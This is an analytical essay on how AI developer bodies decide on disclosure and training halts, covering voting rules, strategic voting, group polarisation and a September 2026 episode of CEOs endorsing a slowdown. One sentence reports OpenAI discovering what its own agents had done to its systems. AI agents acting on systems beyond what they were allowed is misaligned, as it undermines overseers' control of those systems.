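Let V be the true net value of disclosing a finding, in arbitrary units, so that V is negative if disclosure does more harm than good. Each of N members estimates V with an independent random error and favours disclosure if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the probability that one member wrongly favours a harmful disclosure, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

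$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose the true value of disclosure is −1, and five members estimate it with independent errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A member favours disclosure only if their error is larger than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability of harmful disclosure is 0.58 if any one member may disclose, 0.03 if a majority must agree, and 0.0001 if all five must agree.

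Adding members makes the first of these figures worse. It is 0.65 with six members, as in the Frontier Model Forum, and 0.97 with 20. The count should include everyone who could publish the finding, which may be far more people than have a vote. If 20 engineers know about it and each can post it online, a vote by five directors does very little to prevent disclosure.

As a group whose members make independent errors grows, the middle of their opinions tends to move closer to the truth, as in the jury theorem described earlier, while the highest estimate tends to move further above the truth, as in the curse.

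These figures assume that members' errors are independent, which they will not be when members rely on the same safety tests. If half the variance in each member's error comes from a source all five share, the probability of harmful disclosure is 0.41 when any one member may disclose, 0.11 under majority rule and 0.015 under unanimity. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make the two voting rules much less safe than they would be with independent errors. If all five members made exactly the same error, the probability would be 0.16 under every rule.

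### Reversing the sign for a halt

Requiring more votes also makes good acts less likely. Let V now be the net value of halting a training run, and suppose the danger is real and the true value is +1. Each member favours the halt with probability 0.84. A majority then agrees to halt with probability 0.97, but all five agree with probability only 0.42, so a body that needs unanimity fails to halt more than half the time. If any single member can halt the run, the body halts it with probability over 0.999. But when the true value is −1, this rule causes a needless halt with probability 0.58.

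| Votes needed out of five | Harmful disclosure or needless halt (true value −1) | Useful disclosure blocked or real danger missed (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.0001 | 0.58 |

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking. When an act needs everyone's participation, the most pessimistic member can prevent it alone. They point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and note that some vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good as well as national interest.

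An industry-wide halt would currently require each company to agree separately, as in the bottom row of the table. Six well-meaning companies with the error rates used here would all agree in only 35% of the cases where a halt is right, even if none of them wanted to get ahead of the others.

### Which error is worse and which act can be undone

Requiring a majority to halt a run can do less damage than letting any one member halt it, even though a missed danger is usually much worse than a needless halt. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and a missed danger does 99 times as much damage as a needless halt. With the error rates in the table, the body's mistakes do as much damage as 567 needless halts if one vote is enough to halt. The figure is 183 if it needs two votes, 92 if it needs three, 361 if it needs four and 1,145 if it needs five. The majority does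 best because harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, and letting any one member halt a run would stop more than half of the harmless ones.

If 100 of the 1,000 runs are dangerous, requiring two votes becomes the best rule. It does damage equal to 190 needless halts, compared with 335 for a majority. Nobody knows how common dangerous runs are, so nobody can calculate the right number of votes for a real body. But requiring unanimity is by far the worst rule in both versions.

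Whether members can undo a decision matters too. They can publish a withheld finding later, but they can't take back a published one. A company can resume a halted run, but the harm from a run that should have been stopped may be permanent. So there is a case for making disclosure hard and halting easy when members are unsure. No single rule would then suit both decisions. In the example, requiring unanimity for both would prevent almost all harmful disclosures but miss 58% of the real dangers. Letting any one member disclose or halt would catch almost all the dangers but allow 58% of the harmful disclosures.

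This presumption can fail. If attackers have already found a weakness, withholding it from the people who could fix it may itself cause irreversible harm. Some losses from a halt, such as time, are also permanent. Bostrom and colleagues add that reversible acts are subject to a milder form of the unilateralist's curse, since people waste effort undoing them and may notice the harm too late. If members disagree, one may keep stopping a training run while another keeps restarting it.

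A body could reduce that risk by letting any member stop a run for a short, fixed time, after which a majority decides whether to extend the halt. This helps only if members learn something during the halt, since voting again on the same estimates would only add a delay. If each member obtains a second, independent estimate as good as the first and votes on the average of the two, the majority's error rate falls from 0.03 to 0.004.

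### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people who could act or block alone, and who want to serve the common good, should become less willing to use that power, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to comply.

The members can talk before they decide. If the five in the example pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the probability of a harmful disclosure would be 0.013, which is lower than under a majority vote. But members may still disagree after discussing all the evidence, and sometimes they can't safely discuss it, because telling four rivals about a finding to get their opinion on revealing it already discloses it.

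Members who can't talk to each other can correct their own estimates. In an auction, a careful bidder asks what the prize is probably worth if nobody else was willing to pay as much, and bids less as a result. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to publish should ask how good an idea publishing probably is if everyone else with the same finding has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before its holder acts. When the true value varies with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a person acting alone needs an estimate above zero, each of two people needs one above 0.54, and each of four needs one above 1.

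For the five members here, if the true value is as likely to be +1 as −1, the best threshold is 1.14. It lowers the probability of a harmful disclosure from 0.58 to 0.08, while a useful one still happens with probability 0.95. The members don't have to talk to each other, but each needs some idea of how many others hold the finding, and the threshold is right only if they all apply it. The authors doubt that people can usually reason this way, since real decisions seldom come with a single number.

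The remaining way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the group's tallest member decide. A harmful disclosure would then happen with probability 0.16, since only one person's error would count. Deferring to existing laws and customs is more plausible. A group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information open to misuse after two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons. National law protects less well where several countries are involved, because the country that most favours an act is the most likely to permit it.

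Where no suitable institution exists, people can create a procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The microbiologists acted by consensus, but a majority vote would also work, because it in effect follows the median estimate, so one person's large error cannot decide the result. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would approve.

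Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. Giving one to everyone who could carry out the act is simple, but it leaves out people who thought the act a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A body made up only of frontier developers would likewise leave out any company that had judged frontier training too dangerous to attempt. There may also be reason to exclude some people who could carry out the act. In their example, five countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will do as it likes. Giving the fifth a say in what the others do seems unfair, and excluding it would encourage countries to accept the result.

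The main objection to the principle is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to them would presumably have voted against publication. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the principle might not have improved the past on the whole. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

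According to the reply, the principle depends on which way a group already leans. The case for conformity is strong for instructions for building a weapon, because many people might come to hold them and one release is enough. It is much weaker for evidence that a company's own model has behaved badly. The people who hold that evidence usually work for the company and have personal reasons to keep quiet, so disclosure may already be too rare.

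### Voting against one's own evidence

So far, each member has voted according to their own estimate. The jury theorem also assumes this "sincere voting". Under a unanimity rule, members who want the group to get the right answer can have good reason to vote against their own estimate.

Suppose all five members must agree before the body discloses a finding, and the true value of disclosing it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One member's estimate is −0.5. On that evidence alone, the chance that disclosure would do good is 27%, so the sincere vote is "no". But this vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote "yes", because a "no" from any of them would block disclosure. If all four vote "yes" sincerely, four separate pieces of evidence favour disclosure and one weak piece counts against it. The chance that disclosure would do good is then 99.7%, so the member should vote "yes" despite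 their own estimate.

But the other four can reason in the same way, and if they do, their "yes" votes are much weaker evidence than they seemed. The members' strategies settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. If all members use the same cut-off, they each vote "yes" unless their estimate is below −1.14. Someone who could block alone should thus be less reluctant to act, which is the reverse of the correction for the unilateralist's curse, where someone who could act alone should be more reluctant.

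In this equilibrium, a harmful disclosure goes ahead with probability 0.05, compared with 0.0001 under sincere voting, and a useful one with probability 0.92, compared with 0.42. Strategic voting therefore makes unanimity more accurate overall, but it removes most of the protection against harmful disclosures that was the reason for choosing unanimity. Under majority rule, a member's vote matters only if the others are split two against two, and nobody has a reason to vote insincerely in this example. The probabilities are then 0.03 and 0.97, both better than under unanimity with strategic voting.

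Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, made this argument about juries. In their model, when jurors vote strategically, requiring a unanimous verdict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person. This undermines the common assumption that unanimity protects innocent defendants but lets more guilty ones go free. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* says of this result that the trade-off between accuracy and avoiding the worse error "may be illusory".

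In the model, each juror sees one of two signals, guilty or innocent. The table applies this model to a group that must agree unanimously to halt a training run. It assumes that each member's evidence is right 70% of the time, that the run is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that halting a safe run is as bad as continuing a dangerous one.

| Members | Needless halts under unanimity | Missed dangers under unanimity | Either error under majority rule |
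|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 5 | 18% | 49% | 16% |
| 11 | 21% | 48% | 8% |
| Limit as the group grows | 23% | 47% | 0% |

Under a unanimity rule, members with reassuring evidence are more likely to discount it as the group grows. They vote to halt 31% of the time in a group of three and 81% of the time in a group of 11. Compared with a majority vote, unanimity prevents some needless halts in a group of three, but in groups of five or more it leads to both more needless halts and more failures to halt when needed.

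### What people did in the laboratory

People may not reason this way, so Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups facing a problem like a jury's. Each participant had private information pointing to one of two states, analogous to guilt and innocence. The researchers varied whether a group had three or six members, whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could deliberate before voting.

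Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants whose information pointed to innocence voted to convict. This is hard to explain as sincere voting and roughly matches what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted for individuals. But contrary to the theory, groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule.

Those two findings can both hold, because a body that requires unanimity acts wrongly only if every member votes to act. In the five-member example with two signals, the theory predicts that members vote against reassuring evidence 58% of the time, which produces needless halts in 18% of harmless cases. If they did so only 30% of the time, strategic voting would still be common, but the rate of needless halts would fall to 3% and the missed-danger rate would rise from 49% to 69%. So a real body that required unanimity might keep much of its protection against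 acting wrongly, but it would often fail to act when it should.

The experiment is decent evidence that some people notice when their vote would be decisive and adjust how they vote. It is weaker evidence of how often the directors of an AI company would do so, since they rarely know how reliable their evidence is and may have to defend their votes afterwards. Unlike the laboratory participants, a director may expect questions about a vote to publish a dangerous finding, which is a reason to vote according to their own evidence.

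Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal Voting*, examined a different pressure, the possibility that a group needing more than a simple majority may fail to decide at all. They tested whether this sways people towards verdicts that conflict with their own conclusions. According to the paper's title, the opportunity to tip a decision "skews juries and other voting outcomes". They note that when the US Supreme Court ruled out non-unanimous verdicts in criminal trials in 2020, it relied partly on the assumption that jurors vote for what they believe.

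### Whether discussion removes the problem

The strategic argument above assumes that members vote without telling each other what they know, which is unusual for a committee. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added two features of real juries to the model and found conditions under which each makes sincere voting an equilibrium again. Under those conditions, unanimity did better than any other rule.

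One feature is communication. Coughlan's jurors hold a nonbinding straw poll and see the totals before the real vote. If they all want the same verdict on the same evidence, none has any reason to mislead the others. The poll then shows how many pieces of evidence point each way, so they all reach the same conclusion and vote for it, whatever the voting rule. No juror has to guess what the others know by supposing that their own vote is decisive.

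The other feature is a mistrial. If jurors can't agree, the defendant faces a new trial instead of going free, so a single holdout can't force an acquittal. A developer body could copy this by requiring a unanimous vote either to go ahead or to halt, and ordering more tests when members disagree. This rule would be accurate but slow. If five members each have independent evidence that is right 70% of the time and vote sincerely, they agree in only 17% of rounds, so they would need about six rounds on average, even with fresh evidence each time. The body would also have to decide whether training continues during the tests, and that choice could matter more than the final vote.

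Coughlan's result for the straw poll depends on members agreeing about how much evidence is enough. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, showed how it fails when they disagree, using three jurors who each hold one piece of evidence. Suppose, similarly, that three members each see one test result and report it to the others, and that all three must agree to halt training. A wary member wants to halt if at least one result is alarming, while a strict member wants to halt only if all three are.

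A wary member who has seen a reassuring result now gains by calling it alarming. The lie changes the outcome only if the other two results are alarming and a strict member still needs persuading, and in that case the wary member wants the halt. If the other results turn out reassuring, the wary member can still block a halt by voting "no". Lying carries no risk, so strict members have no reason to believe the reports.

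Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. It might persuade two other wary members to halt when all three results were reassuring, and the liar's one "no" vote would not stop them. This risk can keep members honest, provided they don't know who is wary and who is strict. If each result is right 70% of the time, everyone reports truthfully only when each member's chance of being strict is between 43% and 57%, according to Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula and its mirror image for strict members. If results are right 90% of the time, the range widens to between 26% and 74%. Austen-Smith and Feddersen also proved, much more generally, that unanimity cannot support full honesty unless everyone knows that the members always want the same thing.

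Asking members to declare their leanings before a discussion can therefore make the discussion less honest. AI developers' leanings are often already public, and companies have commercial reasons to want different outcomes, so a joint body should not expect unsupported reports to be reliable under any voting rule.

A better remedy is to ask for proof. Later theoretical work found that if members can back up their reports with verifiable evidence, the ranking reverses and unanimity becomes the best rule for getting members to share information. A developer body would therefore ask for test logs detailed enough for another member's staff to rerun the test. A member who wants a halt then can't invent an alarming result, but may still be able to leave out a reassuring one.

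It is also unclear how much the exact number of votes matters after an open discussion. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, proved that if members can talk freely before voting, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Members can settle the decision in discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. Under unanimity one person can still overturn the agreement, so fewer outcomes are possible. The theorem covers which outcomes could happen, not which will, so a body needing three votes out of five may still decide differently in practice from one needing four. But it does suggest that people drafting a charter should worry more about whether to give anyone a veto than about whether to require three votes or four.

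Gerardi and Yariv report that participants in an experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tended to reveal their private information when they deliberated, but not as fully as Coughlan's model predicts. They also cite an experiment by Blinder and Morgan, in which groups solved a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem and could talk before voting. Groups that needed unanimity were not significantly slower to decide than those that needed a majority. This is mild evidence against the common complaint that unanimity takes too long, though people solving a puzzle have no reason to hold out for weeks.

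## Group polarisation: how discussion moves a body's judgement

Psychologists have found that discussion tends to move a group's members further in the direction they already lean. A group that leans slightly towards taking a risk tends to favour a bigger risk after talking about it, and a slightly cautious group tends to become more cautious. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) ranks this effect, known as group polarisation, among the most robust patterns found in deliberating bodies. If five members of a developer body each lean slightly towards continuing a training run, a meeting could leave them confident that the run is safe even though nobody has tested anything new.

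### What counts as polarisation

Measuring polarisation requires a scale with a neutral point. Members might rate a proposed halt from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), with 0 as neutral. Let $\bar{x}_0$ be the members' average before the discussion, $\bar{x}_1$ their average afterwards, and *r* the neutral point. The group has polarised if both averages are on the same side of *r* and:

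$$|\bar{x}_1 - r| > |\bar{x}_0 - r|$$

*Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) applies the definition only to groups whose members all start on the same side. "Extreme" here just means further from neutral, so a group can polarise towards the truth.

Members who start at +1, +2 and +3 and all settle on +2 have converged without polarising. If they all settle on +3, they have done both. In an information cascade, people speak or act in turn, and the later ones follow the earlier ones instead of their own evidence. They adopt an existing position, whereas a polarising group moves past its starting average. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group suppressing doubts to preserve its unity, but a group can also polarise in a frank discussion.

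In everyday use, "polarisation" usually means two camps drifting apart. *Knowledge through social networks* notes that this often conflicts with the psychologists' sense of the word, because when a group moves together towards an extreme, its members may disagree less than before.

A group's average can also become more extreme merely because a dissenter moves towards the others. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the example of four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2. Only the person at −2 moves, to 0, and the average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, though nobody holds a stronger view than before. Lamm and colleagues reviewed ten published studies and attributed much of the reported effect to this kind of movement, but not all of it, because in one study individual positions also became more extreme.

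### What the experiments found

James Stoner discovered the effect in 1961, in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the time, most people assumed that committees compromise and so avoid risk. Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management 12 problems about risky choices. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job considers moving to a new company, and the students had to state the lowest chance of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then gave their private opinions again.

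Twelve of the 13 groups shifted towards risk, accepting lower probabilities than their median member had beforehand. Sunstein reports that 39% of private opinions also became riskier, while 16% became more cautious and 45% did not change.

Other researchers soon found problems on which groups reliably became more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. They also noticed that Stoner had found the largest shifts on problems where students favoured risk from the start. So discussion was strengthening the group's initial lean, whether towards risk or caution.

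Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that group polarisation extends beyond decisions about risk. They asked French secondary-school students to discuss statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, and to rate them from −3 to +3. The average view of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and the average view of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. These shifts were modest, but they persisted when the students answered individually after the discussion.

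Sorting people by opinion can produce larger effects. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) formed separate groups of more and less racially prejudiced students and had them discuss race relations, without requiring them to agree. According to Lamm and colleagues, on a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41, so the gap between them grew by more than half.

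The largest study of this kind, *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), reports on more than 500 mock juries involving over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. When juries rated how severely to punish a company, they polarised as expected: high ratings rose and low ones fell. But when they set damages in dollars, their verdicts were systematically higher than their median member's figure, even when that figure was low. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. Most of the law students in a follow-up agreed that it was easier.

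*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in like-minded groups, drawn from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), which covers two such exercises, adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so people were not just saying what the others in the room wanted to hear.

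Most of these participants were students or ordinary citizens who met once and lost nothing if they were wrong, and none were deciding whether to halt a training run. But expertise may not protect a group from polarisation, since Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes US federal judges as highly susceptible too.

### Why discussion pushes a group further

One explanation, persuasive-arguments theory, is that discussion moves members through the arguments they hear. Members who lean towards a halt will mostly have thought of reasons to halt, and not all the same ones. Suppose each of five members arrives with two reasons to halt and one to continue. If the reasons to halt are all different but everyone has the same reason to continue, each member leaves with ten reasons to halt and still only one to continue.

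Whether the resulting shift is a mistake depends on where the members' reasons came from. Suppose danger and safety seemed equally likely at first, and each of five members has independent evidence that alone would raise the probability of danger to 60%. Together, the evidence raises it to 88%, so members who become much more alarmed in the meeting are reasoning correctly. If all five got their 60% from the same safety test, the probability should still be 60% after they talk. Real groups can easily mistake shared evidence for independent evidence, because a test result sounds like more evidence when five people mention it.

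Social-comparison theory instead focuses on how people want to appear. In a group that admires boldness, someone who thinks of themselves as bolder than average may find that the others are just as bold, and take a bolder position to stay ahead. This can happen without any arguments, and in experiments, learning only other people's positions produced a shift about half as large as discussion did. Sunstein observes that this is not decisive evidence for the theory, because other people's opinions are also information about what is right.

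Psychologists argued over these theories throughout the 1970s. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintained that social comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for the shift, against critics who thought it motivated the shift and arguments only helped. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested the theories more sharply, using 455 undergraduates in groups split evenly between two opposing sides. If people are trying to excel at what their own side admires, discussion should widen the gap between the sides. If they respond to arguments, it should narrow the gap, because each side hears reasons it had not considered. The gap narrowed greatly, and although ordinary polarisation also appeared, it was small by comparison.

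Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 21 articles found support for both theories. The average correlation was about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments and about 0.44 in tests of social comparison. He concluded that the two processes work together and that arguments usually matter more.

Agreement also makes people more confident, and confident people take stronger positions. Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez found that talking to others made participants surer of their decisions without making the decisions better. Repeating their own views also made group members more extreme in an experiment by Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), which varied how often members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. The effect was larger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments.

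Group identity can strengthen polarisation. Russell Spears and colleagues had students discuss political issues over computers, either from separate rooms or face to face, and emphasised group membership to only some of them. Opinions polarised most among students who could not see each other and had been told to think of themselves as a group, and least among those who could not see each other and thought of themselves as individuals. A rival group also strengthens polarisation. American AI companies have an obvious rival in Chinese developers, and joint calls between these companies' staff may come fairly close to the condition in which Spears's students polarised most.

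Gabbay and colleagues offer a mechanism that requires no bias in the arguments and no stubborn extremists. People often argue about a probability in order to settle a quantity, such as the size of a bet. In their model, the best bet *w* for someone who thinks the probability of winning is *p* is:

$$w = \frac{2p-1}{8\alpha p(1-p)}$$

where α measures aversion to risk. With α at 0.067, a value they use, three people who want to bet $2, $5 and $8 must think the probability of winning is 63%, 75% and 82%. The middle person is exactly halfway between the others in dollars but much closer to the boldest in probability, which is what they are arguing about. Those two therefore find it easiest to agree, and the group settles at about $6.50 instead of $5. A developer body that argues about the probability of danger in order to decide how long a halt should last could drift in the same way. Nobody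 knows the shape of that relationship, so the direction of the drift is also unknown.

### Caution or risk in a developer body

Suppose a developer gives the same test results to two committees, one of safety researchers who lean towards a halt and one of product managers who lean towards continuing. Polarisation theory predicts that discussion will push the committees further apart and make each more certain. The first would order more needless halts, and the second would miss more dangers. Whoever picks the members may therefore have largely decided the outcome.

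The evidence for shifts towards caution is weaker than for shifts towards risk. In a 1971 experiment by Colin Fraser and colleagues, summarised by Lamm and colleagues, groups moved from 2.42 to 1.67 on a seven-point scale when they already leaned towards the risky option, but only from 5.27 to 5.45 when they leaned towards the cautious one. Only the shift towards risk was statistically significant. Some arguments may also be easier to make than others, as they were for the mock juries. "We can't rule out a catastrophe" and "our rivals won't stop" are both powerful arguments in a meeting, and it is unclear which would usually be more persuasive.

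It is also unclear what counts as neutral. Opinion scales have a marked neutral point, but for a body judging danger it could be either a probability of 50% or the body's own threshold for halting, which may be far lower. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the members' estimates run from 15% to 30%. They all favour a halt, so if the threshold is the neutral point, discussion should strengthen that support. But if they spend the meeting on whether the model is dangerous, they all think it probably isn't, and discussion may push their estimates down, perhaps below 10%.

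Some evidence supports this worry. In Chicago Booth's account, people rate a product's chance of reaching a sales target on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 8 (certain), with 5 as fifty-fifty. A group with a median of 6 before discussion will usually end at 7, and one with a median of 3 will usually end at 2.

Gabbay and colleagues had groups of three discuss bets on American football. A bet on the favourite paid out only if that team won by more than a stated margin. Groups that backed the favourite shifted towards larger bets, but groups that backed the underdog didn't. Standard theory predicts a shift in both, because all three members of each group were on the same side of the bet. The researchers attribute the difference to fans arguing about who would win the game, which is an easier question than whether the favourite would beat the margin. Someone can bet on the underdog and still expect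 it to lose, so the underdog's backers didn't all agree about who would win.

Sunstein points out that polarisation also gets worse if members leave because they dislike the group's direction. When a worried safety researcher resigns from a developer, the average opinion of the remaining staff becomes less cautious even before any discussion. Sunstein also suggests that groups which meet repeatedly may shift a little further each time, until new members or an outside shock stop them. He had no experiment to support this and called it a thought experiment. It would be worth testing on the companies in the White House Accord, which have promised to meet regularly.

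### The endorsements of 12 September 2026

On a Saturday in September 2026, the heads of four rival developers publicly endorsed slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times in US Eastern time. At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers needed to pace their work. About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

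The day's events fit the definition of group polarisation poorly. Polarisation requires a discussion, and a measure of opinion before and after it. The posts show only where the four men stood at the end, and none of the others went further than Amodei. Altman, for instance, stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Polarisation could still have happened earlier, inside each company or in the talks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already holding about a standards body. Those talks did not include Musk's company.

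A cascade fits the timing better. Suppose four executives each have independent evidence about whether slowing down is wise. Each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they decide privately and all agree, they are right 97% of the time. If they speak in turn instead, and the first two follow their own evidence and agree, the third should join them even with evidence to the contrary, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth should do the same. Agreement among all four is then right only 84% of the time, because it rests on two people's evidence.

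There are signs, however, that the later endorsers were not just following. Altman had said in an interview the day before that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis had written in July about coordinating a slowdown if it became necessary. Musk is more likely to have been following, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, though only one rival had spoken before him. By evening, Hassabis may also have felt some pressure to speak, since his silence would have been conspicuous. Sunstein uses the term "reputational cascade" for a sequence in which people go along with others to protect their standing, whatever they privately think.

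The endorsements may also have been strategic. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the episode was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Posting on social media takes little effort, so the four endorsements are weak evidence of what the people who posted them believed.

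New evidence could have changed all four competitors' views at once. The agreement came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. OpenAI had also been discovering over the summer what its own agents had done to its systems. Shared evidence would explain why the four reached similar views, but not why they all spoke within nine hours.

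Dated private records could tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | Estimates of danger that leaned towards slowing before joint discussions, and were further in that direction after them |
| Cascade | Later endorsers who were undecided or opposed until they saw the earlier posts |
| Strategy | Steady estimates of danger, alongside messages about elections, regulation or making rivals slow down |
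| New evidence | Estimates that rose at all four companies after the same events, before the essay appeared |

Most likely, events over the summer had moved several of the companies towards slowing down, and Amodei's essay then gave their leaders an occasion to say so when it was politically useful. If so, the four endorsements are stronger evidence that the danger was real than a single endorsement would be, but considerably weaker than four independent ones.

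### Discussions that do not polarise

Much of the contrary evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers recruit a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss an issue in moderated small groups and question a panel of experts. They survey participants' opinions before and after this process. Fishkin's groups do not polarise systematically. Sunstein attributes this to the briefing materials, because participants no longer depend on the arguments they happen to bring.

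In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online polls run with Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 with 6,342 people and one on generative AI in 2023 with 1,529. Opinions consistently moved closer together in the control groups, which answered the same surveys without any briefing or discussion. Among people who deliberated, disagreement grew on some issues and shrank on others.

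The more consistent change was in which participants supported a proposal more strongly than others. For every pair of participants, the researchers checked whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly beforehand still did afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the order stays the same and falls as more pairs swap. It was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control group on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. If a group merely drifts further in the direction it already leaned, the order doesn't change, so these participants seem to have reconsidered their views individually.

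In a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and this link was only slightly weaker among members who had said nothing about the proposal. The link was stronger where speakers gave good justifications, but not where they introduced new points. This only partly fits persuasive-arguments theory, which gives novel arguments a central role. The study was observational, so it cannot show that good reasons caused the shifts.

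A review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that about as many reported an increase in polarisation as reported a decrease. Mixed membership probably helps explain the decreases, but *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites recent work in which even like-minded groups became less polarised when the discussion was suitably structured.

Discussion can also make a group more accurate. In an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was considerably more accurate than the average of the initial individual answers. Averaging the answers of just four groups, or 20 people, gave a more accurate result than averaging the whole crowd's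 initial answers. But the participants had no stake in what the answers were, and the groups did not talk to each other, so one group's mistake could not spread to the rest.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange views without meeting. They send anonymous estimates to a coordinator, who returns a summary, often with reasons, and asks them to revise over several rounds. In a 1999 review of the experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from having any structure.

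Discussion sometimes changes very little. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations. Even so, the two groups barely converged. By the end, the median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

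These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are now dated, but some can be checked. When the institute scored them in 2025, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. So the discussion had avoided polarisation, but it had also failed to move the superforecasters towards the experts, who were less wrong about AI. This is probably because participants had heard most of the arguments before. Evenly split groups depolarise least on familiar public controversies for the same reason. Members of a developer body who have argued about AI risk for a decade may behave more like the participants in this tournament than like Stoner's students.

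### Private estimates before discussion

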